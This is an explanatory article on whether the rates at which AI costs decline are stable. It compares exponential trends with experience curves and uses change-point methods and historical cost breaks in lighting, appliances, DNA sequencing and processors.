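# How stable are the rates at which AI gets cheaper? Trend models, change-point detection and forecasting

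## What a cost-decline rate measures and why its constancy matters

A cost-decline rate is the speed at which the cost of something falls. For artificial intelligence, researchers usually give it as a factor per year. At 13x per year, work that costs $13 today will cost $1 a year from now. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by 13x per year over the past five years.

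Forecasters extend such rates into the future. For example, a company might plan a service that uses $10 of AI for every customer request and makes money only once that cost falls below one cent. To estimate the cost in three years, the company divides $10 by 13 three times and gets a little under half a cent, so it might start building now. This calculation assumes that the rate of the past five years will hold for the next three, and that the 13x describes the same kind of cost as the company's $10.

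### Four costs

People who write about AI use "cost" for at least four quantities, and one of them has been going up.

Developers price language models in dollars per million tokens, where a token is a unit of text of roughly three quarters of a word. Token prices fell sharply in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributed the fall to cheaper open-source models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Over the same period, the rent for the chips that run these models rose. The price of a token can therefore fall while the expense of producing it grows, which reduces the seller's margin. Most published "costs" of AI are the prices customers pay, which may be more or less than what the seller spends.

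The amount of work a token buys also varies between models. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in the token charge for storing a prompt for reuse. Yet the average task in a test suite run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures models' performance and prices, cost $3.69 with Fable 5.1, up from $3.14 with its predecessor, because the newer model's reasoning and answers cost more.

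The cost of reaching a fixed performance level accounts for this. A researcher picks a test and a score, say 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. For each model that reaches the score, the researcher multiplies the number of tokens it used by their price, then keeps the cheapest result available at each date. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token counts and prices in this way for tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the cost at a given score fell by around 5x to 10x per year between April 2024 and November 2025. The company with the $10 request needs this measure of cost because it wants a certain quality of answer and does not mind which model supplies it.

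Training costs can also be compared at fixed performance, by measuring what it now costs to build a model as good as an old one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations with a training run that cost about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5x per year. This rate is an average calculated from only the starting and final costs, so it would be the same if nearly all of the fall had happened in the last two years.

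Total spending on the newest models is rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training the most capable models grows 3.5x per year, because developers use 5x as much computation each year and the price of computation falls far too slowly to offset that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Running the best model of the day has also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of putting the record-holding model through their tests rose by 3x to 18x per year. They use a hypothetical case to explain how this can happen while prices fall. If the price of running a model falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old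 one.

So the claims that AI gets 13x cheaper each year and that it gets 3.5x more expensive can both be true. A forecaster who applied the 3.5x spending figure to the $10 request would expect it to cost over $400 in three years.

### Percentages, factors and slopes

Sources state the same rate in different units. If a cost falls by a fraction q each quarter, a share (1 − q)⁴ of it remains after four quarters, so the cost falls by a factor of F = 1/(1 − q)⁴ per year. For example, a fall of 47% per quarter leaves 0.53⁴, or about 0.079, of the original cost after a year, which is a decline by a factor of about 13.

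Statisticians mostly work with the log slope, the slope of the natural logarithm of cost against time. If cost falls by a factor of F each year, the log slope is −ln F per year and the halving time is ln 2 / ln F years. The log slope is useful because it is constant when the cost-decline rate is constant, so the cost follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart instead of the steep curve it makes on an ordinary one.

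| Fall per quarter | Factor per year | Log slope per year | Halving time | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 75x | −4.32 | 1.9 months | about 420,000-fold |
| 47% | 13x | −2.56 | 3.2 months | about 2,200-fold |
| 32% | 4.7x | −1.55 | 5.4 months | about 104-fold |
| 20% | 2.5x | −0.92 | 9.1 months | about 16-fold |

Roodman and Bye also estimate that the cost of a performance level falls 66% per quarter when a model has just reached it and 32% per quarter two years later. They describe the later rate as half as fast, which is right for the percentages. On the log scale, however, the slope falls by nearly two thirds, from 4.32 to 1.55 per year, and the factor by which cost falls each year shrinks sixteenfold.

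Large differences between fast rates of decline look small as percentages, because a cost cannot fall by more than 100%. A 13x decline per year is a fall of 92%, and a 75x decline is a fall of 99%. Rounding also matters a little. A fall of exactly 47% per quarter is 12.7x per year, which compounds to about 2,030-fold in three years. Rounding the annual rate to 13x raises that to about 2,200-fold.

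### How an error in the rate compounds

At 4.7x per year, the company's $10 request would cost 9.6 cents after three years, not half a cent. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 21, and the service that looked profitable would lose money on every request. The cost would fall to one cent after about four and a half years.

An error of d in the yearly log slope multiplies the forecast by e^(dh) after h years. For rates of 13x and 4.7x per year, d is about 1.02, so the forecasts differ by a factor of 2.8 after one year, 21 after three years and about 160 after five.

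An estimated rate can be wrong because the true rate is constant but poorly measured, or because the true rate changes. For GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell 5.3x per year among the models that offered the best combinations of score and price, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4x to 11.5x. Over three years, that interval covers anything from a roughly 15-fold fall to a 1,500-fold one. If the rate is constant, more data would narrow the interval, and old data would help as much as new. But if the rate changes, old data can make the forecast worse, because they describe a process that no longer operates. A longer record then produces a narrower interval around the wrong rate. Constancy should therefore be tested separately from how precisely the average is known.

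### Breaks, level shifts and slope changes

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series of measurements, and its date is the change point. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, note that econometricians tend to say "break-point" where statisticians say "change-point". They also warn that ignoring such changes in estimation leads to flawed forecasts.

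Two kinds of break matter most here. A level shift is a one-off jump in the cost, after which the old rate resumes. A slope change alters the rate itself. The invented series below start at $128 and halve every quarter up to quarter 3. The second column has no break. The third has a level shift, because the cheapest supplier leaves the market and every later cost is 50% higher than it would have been. The fourth has a slope change, with the fall slowing from 50% to 25% per quarter.

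| Quarter | No break | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $128 | $128 | $128 |
| 1 | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| 2 | $32 | $32 | $32 |
| 3 | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| 4 | $8 | $12 | $12 |
| 5 | $4 | $6 | $9 |
| 6 | $2 | $3 | $6.75 |
| 7 | $1 | $1.50 | $5.06 |
| 15 | $0.004 | $0.006 | $0.51 |

In quarter 4, an analyst sees a cost of $12 where the old trend implied $8 and cannot tell whether the level or the slope has changed. By quarter 15, three years after the last value before the break, a level shift leaves the cost at 1.5 times the old trend's value, while a slope change leaves it at 130 times that value. A forecaster can therefore tolerate missing a level shift but hardly a slope change, and the data that distinguish them arrive only later.

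Each stretch of the series follows ln C = a + bt, where C is the cost, t is time and b is the log slope. A level shift changes only a. A slope change alters b and usually a as well, because a is the line's value at quarter 0. In the invented series, extending the line for the slower stretch back to quarter 0 gives a starting cost of about $38 instead of $128, although the cost never jumped. *Multiple Testing of Local Extrema for Detection of Structural Breaks* (2023) avoids this confusion by defining its two types of change point by whether the lines on either side meet there. In one type they meet and only their slopes differ, and in the other there is a gap between them. The slope can also change at a gap, so one break may be both a level shift and a slope change.

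Climate records contain both sudden jumps and changes in trend. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, give the relocation of a weather station as a cause of a jump in measured temperature, and a turn from cooling to warming as a change in trend. The jump caused by a relocation doesn't reflect a change in the climate, and AI prices have similar jumps. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the prices of some older models rose, generally because cheap providers had stopped offering them. They excluded those increases.

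Developers rarely change the price of a proprietary model once it is on sale, so much of the price decline at a fixed performance level happens in steps, when a cheaper model comes out. Over a short period, each step looks like a level shift. A slope change would appear as smaller or less frequent steps, and it takes several steps to notice. Shi and colleagues also caution that a method that looks only for jumps can mistake a steady long-term trend for a series of steps.

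### Three ways for a rate to be unstable

To say that the rate at which AI gets cheaper is "not constant" can mean three different things.

The rate may vary by calendar date. A chip shortage could slow the decline in cost for both easy and difficult tasks, starting in the same quarter. This is the simplest kind of structural break, and forecasters should give recent data more weight after it happens.

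The rate of decline may vary with the age of a performance level, meaning the time since some model first reached it. The slowdown from 66% to 32% per quarter is a claim of this kind. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. This pattern could repeat for every new level without any break in the industry as a whole, but a forecast that ignored it would still be badly wrong. Extending the 66% rate over a level's first three years gives a 420,000-fold fall in price. If the slope of the log price instead eases in a straight line to the 32% rate over two years and stays there, the fall is about 1,600-fold.

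The rate may instead vary by difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and found that cost fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. Each band's rate could stay constant indefinitely. A forecaster would then need to choose the band that matches the task, because an average over all bands would fit almost no task.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because models reach difficult levels later than easy ones. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9x to 900x per year, depending on the performance milestone, and that the fastest falls had all occurred in the most recent year. Those falls might have been fast because price declines were accelerating generally, because the milestones were new or because they were difficult. Following one milestone over time holds difficulty fixed, but its age and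 the date change together. Comparing an old and a new milestone during the same months fixes the date, but the new one is usually also harder. Comparing each milestone in its own first year fixes age, but difficulty and date both differ. Using several tests helps, since models may reach an easy score on one and a hard score on another at about the same time. Within a single test, however, the three explanations can fit the same prices almost equally well.

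## Exponential trends and experience curves

Forecasters of technology costs mostly use either an exponential trend, in which cost depends on the date, or an experience curve, in which cost depends on total production to date. The two models usually fit past data about equally well, but only the exponential trend implies a constant yearly rate of decline.

### Cost as a function of time

The exponential trend is C = C₀e^(−kt), where C₀ is the starting cost, t is time in years and k is the log slope without its minus sign (2.56 if the cost falls 13x per year). The model is often called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found similar trends, mostly slower, in the costs of many other products. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013)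 gives beer production and offshore gas pipelines as examples.

AI researchers also use this form. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes an exponential decline in the price of models that can outperform GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The price per million tokens fell 267-fold, from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, or about 29x per year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) fitted exponential trends to token prices by market segment and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models (only 1.9x per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6x per year). The models in a segment improve over time, so its token price probably falls more slowly than the cost of a fixed performance level.

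The formula doesn't explain why cost falls. It uses time as a proxy for every cause and assumes that the rate of decline is constant.

### Cost as a function of cumulative production

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, observed that the labour needed to build one more aircraft fell by 20% each time the total number built doubled. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, review how researchers have since extended the idea to whole industries. The experience curve is

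C = C₀X^(−w),

where X is cumulative production, measured as a multiple of its starting value, and w is the experience exponent. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−w). Wright's 20% corresponds to w = 0.32. After ten doublings, 0.8¹⁰ or about 11% of the original cost remains.

A technology with a high learning rate can still get cheaper slowly if its cumulative production grows slowly. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated w at 1.45 for neoprene rubber and 0.38 for solar modules, which gives learning rates of 63% and 23%. Yet neoprene's cost fell by only 2% a year, compared with 11% for solar modules. Neoprene's cumulative production would have taken 46 years to double at the rate it was growing, while that of solar modules doubled about every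 two years.

### When the two models agree

Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that X = e^(gt). Substituting this into the experience curve gives

C = C₀e^(−wgt),

which is an exponential trend with k = wg. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In the solar data, w is 0.380 and g is 0.318 per year, and their product, 0.121, matches the measured log slope. Nagy and colleagues made the same comparison for 62 technologies and found close agreement, because production of nearly all of them had grown roughly exponentially.

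An exponential trend and an experience curve give different forecasts when growth in cumulative use changes. Suppose that cumulative use of AI grows 10x per year while cost falls 13x per year. Then w = ln 13 / ln 10, or about 1.11, and the learning rate is about 54%. If growth in cumulative use slows to 3x per year, the experience curve predicts that cost will fall by 3^1.11, or about 3.4x per year. A plot of cost against time would then show a large change in slope, but a plot of cost against cumulative use on logarithmic scales would still be a single straight line.

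Cumulative use also responds with a delay when current use slows, because it includes all past use. The table below uses the same curve and assumes that use has grown smoothly at 10x per year for a long time before anything changes.

| Growth of current use from now on | Fall in cost, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10x per year | 13x | 13x | 13x | about 2,200-fold |
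| Slows to 3x per year | 6.3x | 3.9x | 3.6x | about 88-fold |
| Stops | 3.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x | about 10-fold |

After three years, the company's $10 request would cost half a cent in the first case, 11 cents in the second and a dollar in the third. In the last row, the yearly rate keeps falling even though nothing changes after the start, because each year of constant use adds a smaller fraction to the total.

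Even steady growth does not guarantee a steady rate of cost decline if part of the cost never falls. Ouassou and colleagues give a version of the curve for this case, C = C₀[(1 − α) + αX^(−w)], where α is the share of the initial cost that experience can reduce. If α is 90% and the reducible part falls 13x per year, the total cost falls 5.9x in the first year and only 1.6x in the second. By the end of the second year, the fixed 10% of the initial cost makes up nearly all of the remaining cost.

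### What would count as experience in AI

The assumed 10x growth has to refer to some quantity. Power generation researchers use installed capacity, the number of units or the energy produced, but every obvious choice for AI has a problem.

Tokens served are the closest thing to a count of output, but newer models often use more tokens on the same task, so the count can rise even if people get no more work done. Serving tokens is also an indirect way of learning to make them cheaper. *Densing Law of LLMs* traces falling prices both to better serving infrastructure and to "denser" models, which match the performance of larger ones with fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Engineers may improve the infrastructure through practice at serving, but denser models come mainly from research and training. The study found that density rose faster after ChatGPT's release, which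 fits an experience effect, but the release also drew money and researchers into the field.

Counting training runs would follow the research more closely, but companies don't publish all their runs, and a simple count would give Karpathy's $73 reproduction of GPT-2 the same weight as one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Measuring experience by computation puts large and small runs on one scale, but some of the relevant experience comes from other industries. Ouassou and colleagues note that much of the improvement in solar panels came from semiconductor electronics, and AI likewise benefits from decades of chipmaking. Cheaper computation also leads developers to use more of it, so growth in computation is partly a result of falling costs.

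The estimated learning rate depends on how experience is measured. If experience means the computation used to train the most capable models, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 5x per year, then a 13x decline implies w = 1.59 and a learning rate of 67%, compared with 54% in the illustration. Both curves would fit the past equally well, but their forecasts would differ if, say, use slowed while training computation kept growing.

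Production records often start years after production did, but the missing early history would hardly matter for AI. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing total by dividing the first recorded year's output by its yearly growth rate. For a product growing 1.5% a year, this adds about 67 times the first recorded year's output. At 10x per year, or 900% growth, it adds only a ninth of that year's output.

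### Random shocks and forecast errors

Actual costs deviate from any fitted curve. The traditional approach fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats each deviation as temporary. If a price war halves the cost this year, the forecast for next year still lies on the old line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

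ln C_t = ln C_(t−1) − k + n_t,

where n_t is a random shock with standard deviation s. Here the halving is permanent, and the decline continues at its usual rate from the lower cost. To forecast, one takes the latest cost and extends it by the average past change. In this model a level shift may be no more than a large shock. A slope change is still a structural break, because k is constant.

The variance of the forecast error, measured in the logarithm of cost, is

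s²(h + h²/m)

for a forecast h periods ahead based on m observed changes. During the forecast, h new shocks accumulate, each with variance s², which gives the term s²h. The estimate of k is an average of m changes, so it has variance s²/m. An error in k repeats in every period of the forecast, and multiplying it by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives s²h²/m. This second part grows faster and overtakes the first once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

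For example, suppose the company has observed five yearly changes averaging a 13x decline, with s = 0.5. For a forecast three years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (3 + 9/5) = 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.10, or a factor of 3. The central forecast is 0.46 cents, and one standard deviation either way gives 0.15 to 1.4 cents. If the company also had to estimate s from those five changes, it would use Student's t-distribution to account for the extra uncertainty, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 9.5 cents. The upper end is close to the 9.6 cents that a decline of 4.7x per year would give. Even if the rate never changed, five years of data this noisy would not be enough to rule out a result near that level.

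Lafond and colleagues built the same kind of model for the experience curve. The yearly change in log cost equals −w times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. The error variance becomes s²(h + G²/S), where G is the total log growth of cumulative production over the forecast period and S is the sum of the squared yearly log growth rates in the past. With constant growth g, G is hg and S is mg², so the formula reduces to the one for the random walk. This formula assumes that future production is known, but forecasters have to predict that too, which adds another error.

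Researchers can distinguish an effect of production from a plain time trend only if cumulative production grows unevenly. It usually grows smoothly, because adding up many years of output evens out the fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation, valid for modest fluctuations, in which the yearly growth of cumulative production has tanh(g/2) times the variance of the yearly growth of production, where g is the average yearly log growth of production. This ratio is only 5% when production grows about 10% a year, but 82% when it grows 10x per year, since the latest year then makes up most of the total. A good record of AI production might therefore help separate the two models better than the records of slower-growing products have.

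### How well the models forecast

Nagy and colleagues compared how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based on annual production alone, and two that combined predictors. For each past date, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with the later costs, a method called hindcasting.

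Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The economist William Nordhaus's model, which includes both time and cumulative production, performed worst. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Farmer and Lafond then tested whether the random walk could predict the size of its own errors. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The mean squared error grew roughly as h + h²/m, where h is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes used, but it was about twice what the simple formula predicted. Shocks tended to carry over into the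 following year, and a version of the model with correlated shocks matched the errors. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

They also tested more directly whether the rates were constant, by checking whether older data still improved the forecasts. As they widened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, the forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if the rates were constant. Their data contain structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

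This is good evidence that many technologies have had fairly stable rates, but it applies to AI only loosely. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their full records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 they excluded include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Many of the 53 are industrial chemicals, and the fastest decline, for DNA sequencing, was 2.3x per year, far below AI's 13x. Faster declines were also noisier, with s equal to about 0.02 + 0.76k across the 53 technologies. Extending that line to AI gives an s of nearly 2, four times the value in the company's example, which would make a three-year forecast almost worthless. The line may not hold so far outside the data, but it gives no reason to expect AI forecasts to be unusually precise.

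In 2017, Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts with the experience curve on 51 technologies. They gave it the true future values of cumulative production, which a real forecaster would not have. The experience curve still did only slightly better than the exponential trend, and the two models usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Because production had mostly grown steadily, this was a weak test of how the models perform when growth changes.

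Forecasts of both kinds can also underestimate how fast costs will fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a comparison of expert forecasts with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

### Whether production causes the decline

The experience curve predicts that slower growth in production will slow the fall in cost. This prediction holds only if production causes the fall in cost, and the correlation between the two could have other explanations.

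Lower prices may cause higher production. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), demand rose sharply after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that cost roughly a tenth as much to run as its rivals, because cheap tokens made new uses such as bulk document processing affordable. Nordhaus showed how this effect of price on production can create a false experience curve. In his model, cost falls at a log rate of a + bg, where a is a trend independent of production, b is the true effect of experience and g is the growth of production. Demand grows at d on its own and responds to price with elasticity ε, so g = d + ε(a + bg). An analyst who ignores the independent trend will estimate the effect of experience, w, as (a + bd)/(d + aε) instead of b.

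The figures in the AI illustration could also arise without any learning from production. If b is 0 and a is 2.56, cost falls 13x per year regardless of use. If ε is 0.5 and demand would grow 2.8x per year at constant prices, use grows 10x per year. The analyst again finds w = 1.11 and a learning rate of 54%, but cost would still fall 13x per year if demand growth then slowed.

Research spending can bias an experience curve in a similar way, since it often grows alongside production. A curve with production as its only variable attributes the gains from research to production. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who study technological change, found substantial improvements in technologies that had not yet reached commercial production, which Wright's law cannot explain. Nordhaus's model includes a time trend as well as cumulative production, which could account for such gains. But when both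 variables grow smoothly, the model cannot separate their effects, which helps explain its poor hindcasts.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production in the Second World War because it had not followed price or grown smoothly. The armed forces ordered what the war required with little regard to cost, and output soared, then levelled off or fell. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet labour hours per vehicle continued to fall. This suggests that cumulative output mattered more than the current scale of production.

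They estimated the effects of time and cumulative production together in three datasets. The time trend accounted for 33% of the decline in labour hours across 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles. It accounted for 60% of the decline in the unit costs of 523 military products and 54% of the decline in contract prices for branches of the War Department. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that production experience and independent technological progress were both important, in roughly similar proportions.

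Including the trend also lowered the learning rates. A traditional regression on the labour data, without the trend, gave Wright's 20% per doubling. The preferred model, which included the trend, gave 14% for labour hours, 7% for contract prices and 4% for unit costs.

The wartime evidence is stronger than an ordinary correlation, but parts of it are fragile. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each series of contract prices its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original result. They also had no monthly data on research spending. An earlier study they cite found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped growing once production was cut back, the opposite of the M-20 pattern. Most wartime products also had fixed designs, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

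If AI costs behaved like the wartime average, time and experience would each account for half of the 13x annual decline. If growth in cumulative use then slowed from 10x to 3x per year, costs would fall by about 6.6x per year, compared with 13x under the exponential trend and 3.4x under the pure experience curve. After three years, the $10 request would cost 3.4 cents under the mixed model, half a cent under the exponential trend and 25 cents under the experience curve.

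Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, call the best method "an open question". They expect the models' forecasts for solar and wind power to diverge because deployment has to slow before about 2036, when the two sources would supply all the world's useful energy at current growth rates. For solar electricity in 2050, they forecast about $8 per megawatt-hour with Moore's law and $12 to $15 with Wright's law under plausible deployment scenarios. They consider that gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast and use Moore's law in their main results for simplicity. In the AI illustration, the two models' forecasts differ by a factor of 56 after three years, so a forecaster would need to estimate how fast use will grow.

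## How cost-decline rates changed in earlier technologies

Older technologies have price records that run for decades, and in many of them the rate of decline changes. In *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses* (2017), Wei, Smith and Sohn fitted experience curves to six energy technologies: electronic and magnetic ballasts (two devices that regulate the current in a fluorescent lamp), compact fluorescent lamps, ordinary fluorescent lamps, stationary fuel cells and installed home solar systems. For all except fuel cells, the learning rate rose partway through the record, which bent the curve downwards.

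An earlier report under the same title covered eight technologies and found the same five bends. Dropping two technologies that had no downward bend raised the share with one from 63% to 83%, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often rates change. The researchers also picked technologies that government programmes had supported, in order to study the programmes' effects.

### Bends in the prices of lamps and appliances

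The same three researchers described their method in a companion study of compact fluorescent lamps. Smith, Wei and Sohn (2015), in *Retrospective North American CFL Experience Curve Analysis and Correlation to Deployment Programs*, fitted the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂(X − c)₊,

where Y is the logarithm of price, X is the logarithm of cumulative production and c is the change point. The last term is zero up to c and equals X − c beyond it, so the slope is β₁ before the change point and β₁ + β₂ after it. They tried a range of values for c, kept those that gave a statistically significant β₂, and chose the one with the smallest squared error. Then they repeated the search with two change points. Extra bends always improve the fit, so they compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises each added parameter. Lower scores are better.

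The best global model had one bend, with a learning rate of 20.9% from 1990 to 1998 and 51.4% from 1998 to 2007. In North America the rate rose from 22.3% to 79.2% in 1998, then dropped to −1.0% after 2005, meaning prices had stopped falling. The 1998 bend is well supported, because adding it improved the global score from −46.9 to −89.4. But a global model with a second bend in 2005, after which the decline slowed, scored −89.0. A forecaster in 2007 would have had almost no statistical reason to prefer one of these two models, even though they implied very different prices.

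Wei and colleagues think deployment programmes explain each of the five bends to some degree. The timing is consistent with this for compact fluorescents. In 1998 the US Department of Energy began pooling orders from owners of apartment buildings for a smaller bulb, which brought 16 new models to market. In 1999 the government set the first ENERGY STAR standards for compact fluorescents. Such programmes can lower prices by increasing production and attracting more manufacturers.

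However, other events also coincided with the change. Chinese companies were expanding production of cheap bulbs, and they shifted their marketing to North America after the European Union imposed tariffs on the bulbs in 2001. An electricity crisis in the western United States raised demand that same year. Although utilities had been giving away and subsidising bulbs since the late 1980s, the learning rate stayed near 21% until 1998. The researchers could not separate these causes because there was no comparable market without the programmes.

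The data are weak at the bend because North American sales figures come from one source up to 1997 and another from 2000, and Smith and colleagues interpolated the years between. This affects the global bend less, because one of its sales series runs unbroken from 1990 to 2007. The 79% rate is also flawed because it compares prices with North American sales, although factories supplied the whole world and gained experience from much larger volumes. And because the equation makes the two lines meet at c, a one-off price cut spread over a few years would look like a change in slope.

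In *A retrospective investigation of energy efficiency standards*, Van Buskirk (2014) fitted a similar two-slope model to appliances, with the dates below. The learning rates are converted from the published exponents.

| Appliance | Break in price trend (95% interval) | First efficiency standard | Learning rate before | Learning rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US refrigerators | 1995 (1987–1999) | 1977 | 44% | 65% |
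| US clothes washers | 1987 (1985–1988) | 1988 | 27% | 49% |
| US room air conditioners | 1973 (1971–1974) | 1979 | 17% | 41% |
| US central air conditioners | 1974 (1972–1977) | 1979 | 5% | 18% |
| Dutch refrigerators | 2001 (1987–2003) | 1999 | 16% | 43% |

Van Buskirk concludes that nearly all the breaks occurred around the time of the first standard. This describes lifetime costs, which include electricity, fairly well, but it describes purchase prices poorly. The break in air conditioner prices came at least five years before the standards took effect, the break in American refrigerator prices came 18 years after, and the interval for Dutch refrigerators is too wide to tell. Only the washing machine prices match well. Announcements made before a standard took effect might explain some of the early breaks. The method selects the largest downward bend in each series, so it would return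 a date even if the true rate had never changed.

### New technologies and exhausted ones

The cost trend for DNA sequencing has a much clearer break, with a known cause. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), costs began to fall far faster than Moore's law in January 2008, when the sequencing centres it funds switched to a new generation of machines. The older machines used Sanger sequencing, a method from the 1970s, while the new ones read enormous numbers of DNA fragments at once.

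| Date | Cost per human genome | Average fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | about $7 million | 1.5x per year |
| September 2010 | under $40,000 | about 6x per year |
| 2016 | about $1,500 | 1.8x per year |
| 2022 | about $500 | 1.2x per year |

The first and last costs match DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the institute's data. The American think tank ITIF (2018) gives the 2016 figure. Farmer and Lafond's measured rate of 2.3x per year for DNA sequencing is an average over slow and fast periods.

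Extending the old trend from October 2007 would have given a genome cost of about $2 million in September 2010, at least 50 times too high. The new trend, extended from that point, would have given about $1.40 in 2016, roughly a thousand times too low. People made a milder version of the second mistake. In 2010 Physics Today put the decline at about tenfold a year and reported a speaker's prediction that the $1,000 genome would arrive within a couple of years. The fast decline had faded by about 2012, after switching had delivered most of its gain, and the next large drop came with another new machine.

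This break was partly foreseeable. In 2004, when a draft of a human-sized genome cost about $10 million, NHGRI began funding new sequencing methods, aiming to cut that to $100,000 in five years. A forecaster who followed this research could have assigned some probability to a sudden drop in cost, even though a trend fitted to Sanger sequencing prices contained no information about the technology that would replace it.

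Replacement can also be gradual. Electronic ballasts grew from 1% of American ballast shipments in 1988 to 38% in 1998, according to the Lighting Research Center at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which credits federal laws with part of the growth. The learning rate for electronic ballasts rose from 8% in 1986–1991 to 23% in 1992–2005. Ballasts made up 90% of the manufacturing cost of compact fluorescents in the late 1980s, so cheaper ballasts probably helped lower bulb prices. But the learning rate for ballasts changed about six years before the rate for bulbs did, which suggests that cheaper ballasts were not the only cause of the change in bulbs.

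The performance of a single computer processor core grew by roughly 50% a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, then by roughly 20% a year over the following decade. At a constant price per chip, performance per dollar would rise 58-fold in ten years at the first rate and sixfold at the second. For decades, chipmakers had been able to shrink transistors and run them faster without increasing the power used per unit of chip area. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when heat became the limit and clock speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz, and chipmakers had no equally good source of improvement ready to replace it.

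The size of the slowdown depended on the task. Transistor counts kept rising, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip. Programs that could divide their work among cores were affected less than those that had to run one step at a time. A forecaster who tracked only transistor counts would have missed the break, although it was large for users of ordinary software.

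### Prices that fall towards cost

A shrinking margin can make technical progress look faster than it is. Suppose a product's cost falls 10% a year and its maker charges twice that cost. If competitors push the price down to 1.2 times cost over four years, the price falls about 21% a year in that period and 10% a year afterwards, even though cost falls at the same rate throughout. Conversely, if a seller with little competition holds its price steady while costs fall, buyers see no progress.

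North American bulb prices followed this pattern. They fell steeply from 1998 and levelled off after 2005. Smith and colleagues suggest that larger volumes and better manufacturing may explain most of the price decline in the 1990s, while shrinking margins played a larger part in the 2000s. They had no record of manufacturing costs, so they could not measure how much each factor contributed.

Solar modules may have gone through a similar squeeze early on. Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, found that module prices fell 20-fold from 1975 to 2001, or about 11% a year, but that the experience curve became shallower around 1980. Nemet attributes the fast decline before then partly to growing competition, thinner margins, standardisation and a shift to lower-quality modules. Margins and quality can only fall so far, but forecasters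 in the 1970s treated the whole decline as repeatable and predicted much faster progress than followed.

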